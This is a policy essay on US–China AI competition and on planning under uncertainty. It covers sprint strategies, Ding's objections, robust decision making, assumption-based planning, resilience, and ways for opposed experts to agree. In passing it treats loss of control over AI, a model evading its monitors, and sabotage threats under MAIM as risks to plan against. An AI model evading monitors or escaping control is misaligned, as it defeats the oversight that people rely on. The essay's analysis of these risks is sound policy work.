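It can make sense to plan for an AI race with a decisive winner even when such a race is unlikely, because the possible mistakes differ in whether they can be corrected. If the United States sprints for a decisive lead that doesn't exist, it wastes a great deal of money but can change course. No later policy could undo permanent Chinese dominance if the United States held back and China gained it.

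Suppose an unnecessary sprint would waste $1 trillion, and Chinese dominance would do harm worth $50 trillion. A sprint that was sure to prevent that harm would be worth running if the chance of Chinese dominance without it was above 2%. If the sprint only halved that chance, the threshold would be 4%. If China could copy every advance, the sprint might not reduce the chance, and then no probability of Chinese dominance would justify the cost. A planner who followed the maximin rule would ignore the probabilities and choose the policy with the least bad worst outcome. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic instead argue that the danger is realistic and that their policies would reduce it, so objections to either premise matter.

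### Ding's seven objections

Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questioned seven of Anthropic's assumptions in his newsletter, ChinAI. He started with the two-year timetable, writing that he had been hearing since 2017 that AGI was two years away. If AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, chip controls have more time to backfire, because China can develop its own chips and supply chains that later controls cannot reach. A reader replied that Ding had barely considered AI that improves itself. That reply is stronger now than it was in May. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment reported that researchers increasingly found that their models helped them build better ones faster. A serious chance that transformative AI is close is also enough reason for someone planning for the worst to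 use the short timetable.

Ding then rejected the claim that an army could field new AI capabilities within weeks. He had studied more than ten technologies used across the whole economy and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. In a more recent example he gave, a team of three OpenAI engineers had AI write all the code for a product, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor work. Hacking is the best counterexample, because a small team can use new software without building a factory or retraining an army. Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model to selected partners in April 2026, and the makers of Firefox fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs that month as in an average month of 2025. Hackers with the same model could have looked for the same bugs. A delay of weeks is plausible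 for cyber operations but much less so for drones or logistics.

Anthropic also expects China to adopt AI faster if its models are nearly as good. Ding pointed out that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, and that China's armed forces share technology with private industry less efficiently than America's do. Anthropic could answer that China does not need to lead across the whole economy. Its security services already use AI heavily, and the government could give them and its hackers the best models first. That would support the fear of repression and cyberattacks, but not the prediction that China would gain an economic advantage.

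Ding's fourth objection was that Anthropic offered only two futures. He doubted that a China close to the frontier would spread authoritarian rule around the world, and compared the idea with the earlier belief that the internet would spread democracy. He also found it unrealistic to divide AI into American and Chinese systems, since the American company Perplexity lets its subscribers use a Chinese model. Anthropic called the scenarios hypothetical illustrations, so it did not have to cover every possibility, but it left out an important one, in which the United States gains a commanding lead and then loses control of the AI it has built.

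Ding partly agreed with Anthropic that Beijing would get first use of a Chinese equivalent of Mythos. Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might require this, though he cited a study that found it unclear whom the rules cover. He also doubted that AI would help attackers more than defenders. But Beijing has so much power over companies that it may not need a clear rule. And even if AI favours defence overall, the side that gets a model first can attack systems before others repair them.

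His objection about distillation was weaker. He warned that broad rules against it could harm American developers, and noted that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations of pirating books. Neither point shows whether Chinese laboratories depend on distillation. Kyle Chan gave a better reason for doubt in written testimony to a House committee. He said Chinese companies have partly made up for having less computing power with efficient designs that use only part of a model for each piece of text. If so, stopping distillation would slow them less than Anthropic expects. His testimony also supports Anthropic's claim that these companies are short of chips.

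Finally, Ding was not convinced that a large American lead would make AI safer. He noted that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation with China on safety. In September, Chinese commentators made that complaint about Amodei, who wanted both tighter controls and cooperation. The best reply is Aschenbrenner's argument that developers who are well ahead have time to stop and check their work. But they have to choose to do so, and American companies compete with one another as well as with China. Leicht warned that if even one major developer refused to slow down, the risk would remain almost as high. So a lead helps with safety only if something makes every leading company use the extra time to check its work.

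### How a model lead becomes power

Better models do not automatically make a country stronger, even if all of Anthropic's premises are true. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agreed that the United States could not simply stop developing AI, but asked what a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long. America might have the best model for mathematics while China had AI in more factories, vehicles and schools. To turn a model into a drone fleet, a country needs minerals, components, electricity, factories, engineers and trained units. He argued that what matters is a specific gap, such as a rival's ability to attack American weapons systems in ways the United States cannot detect, stop or recover from.

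Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to automate research first and then solve robotics, after which robots would build more factories. This account is coherent, but it makes the Gulf War a poor guide, because the coalition already had its advanced weapons and trained crews. A country with a lead in AI would still have to design, build and deploy its weapons. Construction could take years even with superintelligent engineers, and the lead would have to last that long.

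A cyberattack needs none of this, because the model carries out much of the attack. If the leading country could disable a rival's command systems long enough to make its own advantage permanent, a lead of months might be decisive. If the rival could restore its systems within weeks, or still had nuclear weapons that worked without them, the attack would be very damaging but would not settle the contest. The sprint view therefore depends heavily on how well the rival could recover.

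### More than one worst case

The worst case considered so far is a rival with a decisive lead. The symmetry problem is that other disasters may be just as permanent, and preparing for one can make another more likely.

| Worst case | Policy it favours | Danger the policy adds |
|---|---|---|
| A rival gains a decisive lead | Extend one's own lead | Less time for safety, and a frightened rival |
| People lose control of AI | Slow down or pause | A rival that keeps going may overtake |
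| A rival attacks to prevent a decisive lead | Show restraint and negotiate | A smaller lead if talks fail |
| A rival spreads AI through its economy and armed forces first | Put money and chips into adoption | Less frontier research |

Planning for loss of control leads to nearly the opposite policy from the sprint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejected a pause, partly to keep authoritarian states from building AI first. He suggested instead that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would resume research only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and would then go as slowly as it could without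 losing.

Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long safety work will take. Amodei thinks a year or two would help greatly, and a large American lead might provide that much time. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, which is longer than any lead the United States could plausibly gain, so the country would need an agreement with China. He estimates that the proposed waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

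A lead can also provoke an attack. Bauschard cited a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable. Some American strategists have proposed making such threats deliberately. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the attempt. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that the strategists wanted policymakers to plan for worst cases, and Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* described their recommendation that the United States expand its ability to carry out cyberattacks and watch rival AI programmes more closely. If China followed the same advice, it would target the American lead.

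Chinese developers have their own worst cases. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in a blog post that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and that he kept working because other companies would build the technology anyway (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). His reasoning is close to Aschenbrenner's, with the countries reversed.

A planner choosing between these fears has to consider how likely each outcome is as well as how bad it would be. Suppose that without a sprint there is a 10% chance that China gains a decisive lead and a 5% chance that people lose control of AI. A sprint cuts the first figure to 4% but raises the second to 12%. If the two disasters are equally bad and cannot both happen, the total risk rises from 15% to 16%, so the sprint is a mistake. If the sprint raises the chance of losing control only to 8%, the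 total falls to 12% and the sprint is worthwhile. The decision therefore depends on probabilities that nobody can estimate with much confidence, even though planning for the worst seemed to avoid the need to estimate them.

Some measures reduce one danger without adding much to another. Better security at the laboratories is probably the clearest case. It makes catching up by theft harder for China, which preserves time that developers could use to slow down. It also keeps dangerous models away from terrorists. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both recommend it, and someone who worried more about losing control of AI than about China could accept it too.

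## Looking for policies that work under every assumption

People who disagree about almost everything else in AI strategy usually support better laboratory security. Some analysts want to build as much of the strategy as possible from measures with such broad support. They think planners should make as few assumptions as they can, because a plan may fail if any one of them is wrong.

A planner who wants to avoid axioms starts with a policy and asks what would have to be true for it to fail, instead of following the usual order of forecasting a base case and then deciding what to do. Committee members who put the chance of superintelligence at 5% and 70% can answer that question together, and they may find that they support the same policy for different reasons.

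### Robust decision making

In the early 1980s, researchers at RAND were building detailed computer simulations of combat. When a British task force sailed for the Falkland Islands in April 1982, everyone knew which forces each side had, and there was time to run the models before the fighting began. Sceptical colleagues challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying that their simulations offered insight, not predictions, and the sceptics wondered how useful that insight was.

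Robust decision making grew partly out of that argument. A model that cannot predict a war may still help a commander choose ships. Analysts could have run the simulation three times, with Argentine anti-ship missiles working badly, as well as expected, and far better than expected, and then looked for fleets that coped in all three cases. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts this use of models with searching for a single best estimate of the future. The method has since become common in water and climate planning, and *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) again presents it as a way to improve decisions without improving predictions.

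The procedure has five steps:

1. The people with a stake in the decision list their goals, the actions they could take and the uncertainties they cannot control. Analysts build a model, usually on a computer, that connects all three.
2. They run each candidate policy through the model hundreds or thousands of times, changing the uncertain values each time. They give no combination special status as the base case.
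3. They search the results statistically for the conditions that the failures have in common.
4. They redesign the policy to cope with those conditions, often by adding a rule for changing course, and test it again.
5. The decision-makers compare the surviving policies and choose one that does well against the alternatives across a wide range of futures, even if it is the best policy in none of them.

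The earlier formula for chip controls can serve as a very small model. Under it, controls are worth having if the months of delay times the value of a month exceed the harm. Suppose the delay could be 0, 3, 6 or 12 months, a month could be worth $2 billion, $10 billion or $50 billion, and the harm could be $20 billion or $50 billion. That gives 24 futures. Strict controls are worth having in 12 of them and do more harm than good in the other 12. In 11 of those 12 failures, either the controls cause no delay or a month of lead is worth only $2 billion. A sprinter and a sceptic can both accept this result because it doesn't depend on which futures are likely.

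The analysts would then try to improve the policy, perhaps by letting the controls lapse once Chinese chips are good enough to make the delay negligible. If officials noticed this in time to avoid three-quarters of the harm, the largest loss in the futures with no delay would fall from $50 billion to $12.5 billion. In the worst remaining future, the controls would cause a three-month delay worth only $6 billion and do $50 billion of harm. The new rule wouldn't help in that future, so the analysts would need another change, such as exempting chips used for ordinary commercial work.

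The analysts chose the values that define the 24 futures, and they could have raised the share of failures by adding more futures in which the controls cause no delay. Failure in 12 of the 24 therefore does not mean a 50% chance of failure.

### Assumption-based planning

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a simpler method, developed at RAND for the US Army, that needs no computer model. The Army had based its long-range plans on a most likely world extrapolated from current trends. The RAND team thought this reasonable during the Cold War but dangerous after the Soviet collapse, when no single future was very likely.

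Planners list the assumptions behind an existing plan, including unwritten ones, and pick out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan would have to change significantly without it. It is vulnerable if some plausible event could overturn it before the end of the planning period. For example, the Army assumed that it would fight alongside allies and that its long-range weapons would work. The first assumption was not load-bearing, because the Army could fight alone without changing its operations much. The second was, because the failure of those weapons would have undermined the whole plan.

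Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions in the Army's concept for future operations, eight of them unstated. To find out which were vulnerable, they asked 16 experts to imagine that they had just woken from 30 years of sleep and had to work out the Army's missions. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world. One expert asked whether the United Nations now had the cohesion and military force to enforce sanctions, which pointed to a possible threat to the assumption that the US Army would remain central to keeping order around the world.

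For each assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable, planners prepare three things. A *signpost* is an event or threshold, named in advance, that shows the assumption is failing. A *shaping action* makes failure less likely, and a *hedging action* prepares for it. Dewar's later book *Assumption-Based Planning*, which has the same title as the 1993 study, illustrates the difference between shaping and hedging with a dinner date and an unreliable car. Taking the car to a garage beforehand is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action.

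A good signpost is clear and hard to fake. In the 1980s Royal Dutch/Shell was considering a very expensive platform for a gas field in the North Atlantic. The investment depended on high gas prices, which depended partly on an informal European agreement to limit Soviet suppliers to 35% of the market. Shell's planners thought the limit might not survive a reforming Soviet government, so they named people who might lead one, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. It was harder to find a clear signpost that the United Nations had replaced the United States as the world's policeman. One peacekeeping mission would not prove it, and even several might not.

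The evidence that the method works comes mainly from its developers. According to Dewar, his team found in 1987 that proposed Army doctrine assumed, without saying so, that the United States would keep its lead in long-range weapons. The Army then changed the doctrine to stress the importance of keeping that lead. In late 2000 the team told a manufacturer that its plans depended on continued economic growth, but the market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn. Such cases show that planners overlook assumptions and that outsiders can find them, but not that the planners did better as a result. Dewar and colleagues accepted that no short-term test could prove this.

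### A sprint plan and its assumptions

The method also suits rival plans. RAND researchers, Dewar among them, used it to compare counterterrorism strategies, as beSpacific's *Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies* reported. It works equally well on a plan for AI. A short plan based on the sprint view might read as follows:

*Over the next three years the United States will build a government-scale data centre campus, give it first claim on advanced chips and electricity, tighten chip controls on China, and postpone its next attack submarine. It will reach AGI before China does and gain a decisive lead.*

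Some of the assumptions behind this plan need little attention. Planners who expect AGI to be a large language model may be wrong, but a different kind of system would probably need the same campus. The plan also depends on chips continuing to need electricity, an assumption that is load-bearing but hardly vulnerable within three years. The four assumptions below are both load-bearing and vulnerable.

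| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computing power will produce AGI within three years | Two successive models use far more computing power and barely improve on tests chosen in advance | Fund research into other training methods | Build the campus in stages, and design it to serve ordinary users too |
| China cannot quickly match a breakthrough | Chinese laboratories match two major American advances within three months each | Improve security at American laboratories | Strengthen cyber defences and prepare to compete on adoption |
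| Taiwan keeps supplying advanced chips | China starts stopping ships bound for Taiwan | Work with allies to deter a blockade | Hold a reserve of chips and expand production elsewhere |
| Americans can control the AGI they build | A model evades its monitors during real work | Give safety teams the power to stop a training run | Rehearse shutting the campus down |

The plan would fail if its assumptions about either Taiwan or the control of AI proved false, but it mentions neither subject. Someone who had worked on the campus for months might easily miss these assumptions, so Dewar recommends showing the list to people outside the planning team. The plan's length also matters, because the slow growth of China's chip industry might not undermine a three-year plan, but a ten-year plan would have to account for it as a threat to its chip controls.

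Hedging can cost more money. Suppose the campus would cost $200 billion if the government built it all at once, or $220 billion in four equal stages. If the signpost for a slowdown appears after two stages, the government can stop after spending $110 billion and save $90 billion. If no slowdown comes, it pays an extra $20 billion. On these figures, building in stages makes sense if the chance of such a slowdown is above about 18%. Sprinters would want a higher threshold, because building in stages might also delay AGI. So the planners still need a rough idea of the odds, but they only have to agree on whether the chance is above or below the threshold.

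### Resilience as a strategy for AI

AI strategists have mostly borrowed the aim of these methods without the simulations. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, surveyed existing AI strategies, set out six archetypes and ended with several "no-regret" steps on which a national strategy could begin to build. A no-regret step is an action worth taking under every axiom that planners are considering. Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the AI Era*, a summary written by ChatGPT, lists the aims of the six archetypes as follows:

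- keep American leadership in AI technology;
- speed up the use of AI at home;
- make the United States the hub of the world's AI networks;
- ensure safety and alignment at home;
- share the benefits among Americans;
- share the benefits with the rest of the world.

The archetypes differ in their goals as well as their forecasts, which makes a no-regret step harder to find, because people who agree about the future may still want different things from it. Subsidising AI services in poor countries might serve the third and sixth goals but take money from the fifth. Training officials to test AI systems would probably help with all six.

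In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) proposed making resilience the main aim of policy during the transition to AGI. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. The goal is to avoid disaster and keep its options open whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it. They argue that the belief that AGI will bring a decisive lead is dangerous because it encourages an all-out race.

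Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* draws a parallel with the Cold War, when neither superpower could gain much by striking first because the other would still have enough weapons to retaliate. If the United States dispersed, concealed and hardened its data centres, and could keep essential services running after an attack, a rival would have less reason to attack during a crisis. Mazarr proposes this instead of the threats of sabotage in MAIM. He also recommends a mutual promise not to attack AI projects, better intelligence on China's progress, and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind.

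The essay *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that no state can be confident of winning. Governments do not know which research methods will succeed or how new weapons will perform in war, and they may not know what a rival has already stolen. Chinese hackers in the Volt Typhoon operation, for example, spent years inside critical American infrastructure before anyone found them. The essay therefore recommends "zero-regret" cooperation on safety standards, defensive technology and methods of verifying agreements. Governments could develop these methods without committing to an agreement. Letting inspectors into a data centre would be riskier, although the essay proposes limiting what they can see.

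Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, also recommended resilience in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They argued that policies that assume superintelligence will be hard to control could do serious damage if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. Restricting powerful models to a few companies, for example, would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They preferred to strengthen the institutions and defences that limit harm when something goes wrong, and to treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in itself. Someone who fears AI-designed pathogens could accept the stronger defences and still reject the open release of models, since nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. Their advice on resilience therefore depends on fewer assumptions than their advice against restriction.

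### Jackson's five races

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre divided US competition with China into five races. Four are contests to reach AGI, to use AI for national security, to spread it through the economy, and to supply the world's AI infrastructure. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which both countries should try to avoid. They thought the United States might have a narrow lead in the race to AGI but that its position in the others was much weaker.

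In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argued that resilience would help in all five. He borrowed the idea of "normal accidents" from Charles Perrow, who held that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. AI agents are now entering many such systems. A country's net gain from AI is therefore the benefits minus the harm from accidents, misuse and social disruption.

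Jackson constructed four scenarios between extreme abundance and catastrophe, ranging from a large net benefit to a large net cost. In the two middle scenarios, the winner of the race to advanced AI eventually loses its lead to a runner-up that starts later but has 5% lower costs from AI accidents and disruption.

The result depends heavily on the size of those costs. Suppose each country gains $100 billion a year from advanced AI, and the winner starts two years earlier. If the winner loses $95 billion a year to accidents and disruption, it keeps $5 billion. The runner-up loses 5% less, or $90.25 billion, so it keeps $9.75 billion and catches up about four years after the winner's start. But if the winner loses only $50 billion a year, it keeps $50 billion while the runner-up keeps $52.5 billion, and the runner-up catches up 42 years after the winner's start. If the winner's annual benefits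 also grow because its AI builds better AI, the runner-up may never catch up. Resilience is worth having in each case, but it makes up for losing the race only when accidents consume most of the benefit or the runner-up is much better at preventing them.

Most of Jackson's recommendations concern how people use AI, not how developers build it. Companies could limit the number of actions an agent can take in an hour, and power companies could keep manual controls. Data centre operators could learn to isolate one dangerous system without shutting down the whole site. These measures would make it safer to adopt AI quickly, at home and in the armed forces, and might persuade foreign customers to trust American products. They would also help in an incident before anyone knew whether a hostile state, a criminal or a malfunctioning agent had caused it.

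### The limits of no-regret policies

Politicians who adopt only the policies that everyone supports may leave the most expensive questions unsettled. Sprinters, marathoners and sceptics could all vote for manual controls in power stations and still disagree about a $200 billion campus.

People can agree that a step is sensible without taking it. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, in which only one in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Robust decision making allows much larger policies than a no-regret list does, because it looks for policies that do tolerably well compared with the alternatives. A campus built in stages could therefore qualify, even though a sceptic would never have chosen it.

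Budgets cause more trouble, because a measure that is useful in every future may not be worth its cost in all of them. The same money or engineers could have done something else. If the government spread the campus over ten sites, one attack could not destroy it, but moving data between the sites might slow training. A country that expects a long competition would hardly notice a two-month delay, but one that expects a short race might think it had lost. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned blog review of the Rideout strategy, doubts Frelinger and Mueller's description of it as relatively cheap, citing the cost of hardening and dispersing facilities and setting up new agencies. The reviewer also warns that the effort could slow innovation.

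Some measures make sense under more assumptions than others. Rate limits on agents cost little and need not slow research on new models. Better preparation for pandemics would help against natural diseases even if nobody used AI to design a pathogen. The case for dispersing data centres is weaker, because it rests mainly on the chance of an attack. Planners who say dispersal is worthwhile under every assumption are assuming either that the chance of an attack is substantial or that a few months of delay do not matter.

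Some choices cannot be hedged. A developer either releases a model's weights or withholds them, and cannot take them back after release. A government that lets AI take over most AI research may find it hard to return the work to people. The usual advice is to put off the irreversible choice, run a small trial and prepare for both outcomes. That works while delay does little harm, but waiting may also be irreversible if a rival uses the time to gain a decisive lead.

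A hedge can also change the odds of the outcome it guards against. The blog review suggests that Chinese leaders might see hardened American data centres as preparation for a confrontation. Mazarr would try to reassure them with public promises and openness about American intentions, though he admits there is too little trust for promises alone to be enough.

The most serious difficulty is that planners choose which futures to test a policy against. If their model leaves out AI that improves itself, no number of simulations will show what happens when it appears. Jackson deliberately concentrates on futures between abundance and catastrophe, although he warns against ignoring the extremes. Mazarr assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, through many small advances. If so, no single breakthrough lets one country dominate, and resilience gives the others time to adapt.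 According to the blog review, riding out the transition might only postpone defeat if AI improves itself very quickly. A country could restore its networks after every attack and still fall further behind its rival.

Dewar concedes that planners cannot foresee every way a plan might fail, and says his method helps them find the assumptions they have chosen to make. Robust decision making addresses this limit more fully by letting analysts use several models built by people with opposing views, including one in which AI rapidly improves itself. Adding an unlikely future takes only extra computing time, but leaving out a possible one may hide a disaster. Opponents also find it easier to agree on which futures to test than on how likely each one is.

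But a robust policy is harder to find when the set of futures is wider. Suppose the planners include one future in which a three-month delay loses the race for good, and another in which AI stalls and most of the money spent on the campus is wasted, up to $200 billion if they build it all at once. Building in stages would limit that waste, but it would lose the race in the first future if it took three months longer. If no redesign does tolerably well in both futures, the planners have to decide how much weight to give each.

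## Getting opposed experts to agree on premises

Planners who cannot find a policy that does tolerably well in every future have to decide which futures deserve the most weight. Some analysts propose that people with opposing views decide this together. The participants argue under agreed rules until they have a list of premises everyone will reason from and a list of those they still dispute.

Officials who think alike rarely examine the assumptions they share. Someone who disagreed might at least have made Truman's advisers defend "no appeasement" before they applied it to Korea. A premise that both sides accept is also more likely to survive a change of government. If the two sides cannot agree, they learn which question to investigate next.

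### What divides the camps

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, sorted experts' published statements into three groups:

- The *dominance doctrine* holds that the first actor to build superintelligence will gain a decisive lead. Its AI will improve itself faster than rivals can follow, and will design weapons that could disarm them cheaply.
- The *extinction doctrine* holds that people will lose control of superintelligence and then die out or permanently lose power.
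- The *replacement doctrine* holds that AI will take over many human tasks but leave the basic structure of states and economies intact.

Supporters of the dominance and extinction doctrines expect similar technology to develop at a similar speed, but disagree about whether engineers will learn to control it in time. Supporters of the replacement doctrine doubt that AI will become so powerful. The dominance doctrine is close to the sprint view, and the replacement doctrine covers most marathoners and sceptics. Webster's three camps leave out the extinction doctrine because he did not divide them by whether people can keep control of AI.

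Many experts avoid committing to a single doctrine. Amodei wants to lengthen the American lead, but he also estimates a 10–25% chance of catastrophe, according to Amadori and colleagues. Amadori works for ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and supporters of the other doctrines might describe their own views differently.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) used an algorithm to compare optimistic and pessimistic arguments about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast. The speakers disagreed mainly about forecasts and cause and effect, and much less about moral values, which gives some hope that evidence could bring the camps together. But those arguments were about extinction, jobs and human relationships. Disputes about competition with China may depend more on values, such as whether any one country should control the strongest AI.

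### Eleven points of agreement

Two widely read accounts of the future of AI appeared in April 2025. In *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others described progress accelerating sharply once AI automates AI research. In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to bring gradual change, as electricity did.

That July, Larsen and Kapoor attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington. The participants tried to find strongly held disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, failed. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who was also there, then drafted a joint article, and both sides rewrote it until it represented their views. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) listed eleven points of agreement in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*:

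1. AI will be a normal technology, spreading gradually, until strong AGI exists. By strong AGI they mean systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply.
2. Strong AGI would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed it within the next decade.
3. AI will probably match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years.
4. At the end of 2029 AI may still fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight, and strong AGI will probably not arrive before that year.
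5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
6. Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as people intend, so developers need other defences as well.
7. Current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems.
8. Developers should disclose their safety measures and let independent auditors check them.
9. Governments need the expertise to track the industry.
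10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
11. A secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself out of public view, would be dangerous.

The two groups still disagree about when strong AGI will arrive. Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect it any time soon, and think people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. The groups' dates differ because they disagree about what holds progress back. Kapoor and Narayanan think developers can build strong AGI only by learning from its use in the real world, which takes time however good AI becomes at research. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will speed up dramatically once AI does the research itself. It also predicts that most methods of control other than alignment will fail as AI becomes superhuman.

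Several of the agreements bear on competition. The first and tenth favour the marathon view's policies while strong AGI is some way off. The sixth weakens any sprint plan that assumes the winner will control what it builds. The ninth supports funding people to watch for signposts. The eleventh is hard to reconcile with proposals for a new Manhattan Project, which would be secret by design.

The article does not discuss China. It covers the finish line but not how long a lead lasts, how easily rivals copy or what the rival is doing. Officials could accept all eleven points and still have no agreed basis for deciding on chip controls.

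### RAND's two prerequisites

Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, came closer to addressing rivalry. They argued that to benefit from AI, humanity needs both an "ecosystem" in which people live alongside AI and keep meaningful control over their own lives, and a global security architecture. The architecture must keep competing powers stable enough for anyone to build that ecosystem.

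If the second condition is right, a country cannot make itself safe just by winning. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, an introduction to a Chinese translation published at Fudan University in Shanghai, Yuan (2026) highlighted the paper's claim that Washington and Beijing both want to keep the power to decide their own future. Negotiators could start from that premise even if each side expected to be ahead. Sprinters would find it less neutral, because a decisive American lead might deprive China of that power.

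The two conditions do not specify how much stability is enough or how to achieve it. Mazarr and the supporters of MAIM could all accept them, even though he might propose hardened data centres and they might propose threats of sabotage. Five RAND analysts drafted the paper as common ground for other people to accept, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan signed the joint article with their opponents.

RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* also starts from a broad premise, that increasingly advanced AI will underpin transformational changes to economies and militaries whether companies reach AGI "today or tomorrow". People who expect AGI in 2028 and people who expect it in 2045 can both accept this, but a sceptic who doubts that AI will bring such changes cannot.

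### Five techniques

Organisers who want more than a conversation can choose from several procedures.

| Technique | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Key assumptions check | A draft plan or estimate, and people willing to challenge it | A list of its premises, each marked as solid, doubtful or rejected |
| Delphi rounds | Experts' separate, anonymous estimates and reasons | Revised estimates and the spread that remains |
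| Adversarial collaboration | Two camps with conflicting predictions | A joint test or report, including what they still dispute |
| Crux-finding | A disputed conclusion and each side's conditional forecasts | The questions whose answers would change most minds |
| Strategy game | A scenario, rules, and people playing governments and companies | Decisions, the reasons for them, and patterns across games |

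In a *key assumptions check*, analysts write down every premise behind a judgement, including the unspoken ones. They ask why they believe each premise and what would make it false. Jain (2026), in *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking*, proposed a strict way of recording the answers. Each premise is marked as draft, contested, committed or rejected. Nobody acts on a plan until every premise it depends on is committed, unless the decision-maker overrides the rule and records the risk. If experts still contested whether China could copy a breakthrough, officials who wanted to start the $200 billion campus would have to sign a statement accepting the risk of being wrong about it. Jain designed the scheme for people working with AI assistants and illustrated it with a physics lesson. He offered testable predictions but no results.

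RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. A facilitator asks each expert for an estimate and the reasons for it, circulates an anonymous summary, and asks everyone to answer again. Anonymity keeps a famous or senior member from swaying the others. Suppose two committee members put the chance of superintelligence this decade at 5% and 70%, and a second round brings them to 20% and 50%. They may have discovered that they were using different definitions, one including robots and the other only software, or they may have moved because neither liked being the outlier, and the facilitator would see the same narrowing in both cases.

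An *adversarial collaboration* takes more work. The two camps agree in advance on what would count as evidence for each side, run the test or inquiry together, sometimes with a neutral moderator, and publish a joint account.

*Crux-finding* breaks a dispute into parts. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) gave AI models a procedure that people could also use. The forecaster identifies four to eight sub-questions that the main question depends on and picks out the cruxes, which are those that reasonable forecasters would answer differently. The forecaster then rewrites each crux as a neutral factual question with two contradictory answers, and concentrates on the cruxes whose answers would most change the final probability.

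Suppose Ana thinks there is a 60% chance that an American lead would last two years, and Ben thinks there is a 10% chance. They consider whether a Chinese laboratory will match the next big American advance within six months. Ana thinks a match is 50% likely. She would lower her estimate for the lead to 40% if it happened and raise it to 80% if it did not. Ben thinks a match is 80% likely, and would change his estimate for the lead to 8% if it happened and 18% if it did not. A match would shrink the gap between them from 50 percentage points to 32. Without a match, the gap would grow to 62, because Ana would raise her estimate by more than Ben would. If the chance of a match is 65%, the average of their two forecasts, the expected gap is 42.5 points. So learning the answer should close about 15% of their disagreement on average, although there is a 35% chance that it will widen the gap.

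These calculations need conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens. AI forecasters now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, which could make crux-finding much cheaper. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts first among their remaining problems.

### Do opponents change their minds?

The best evidence on AI comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with 169 people in 2022. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reported that AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate prediction, put it at 0.38%. The two groups debated extensively but moved only slightly closer together.

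The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller, more intensive exercise in April and May 2023, described in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

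| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

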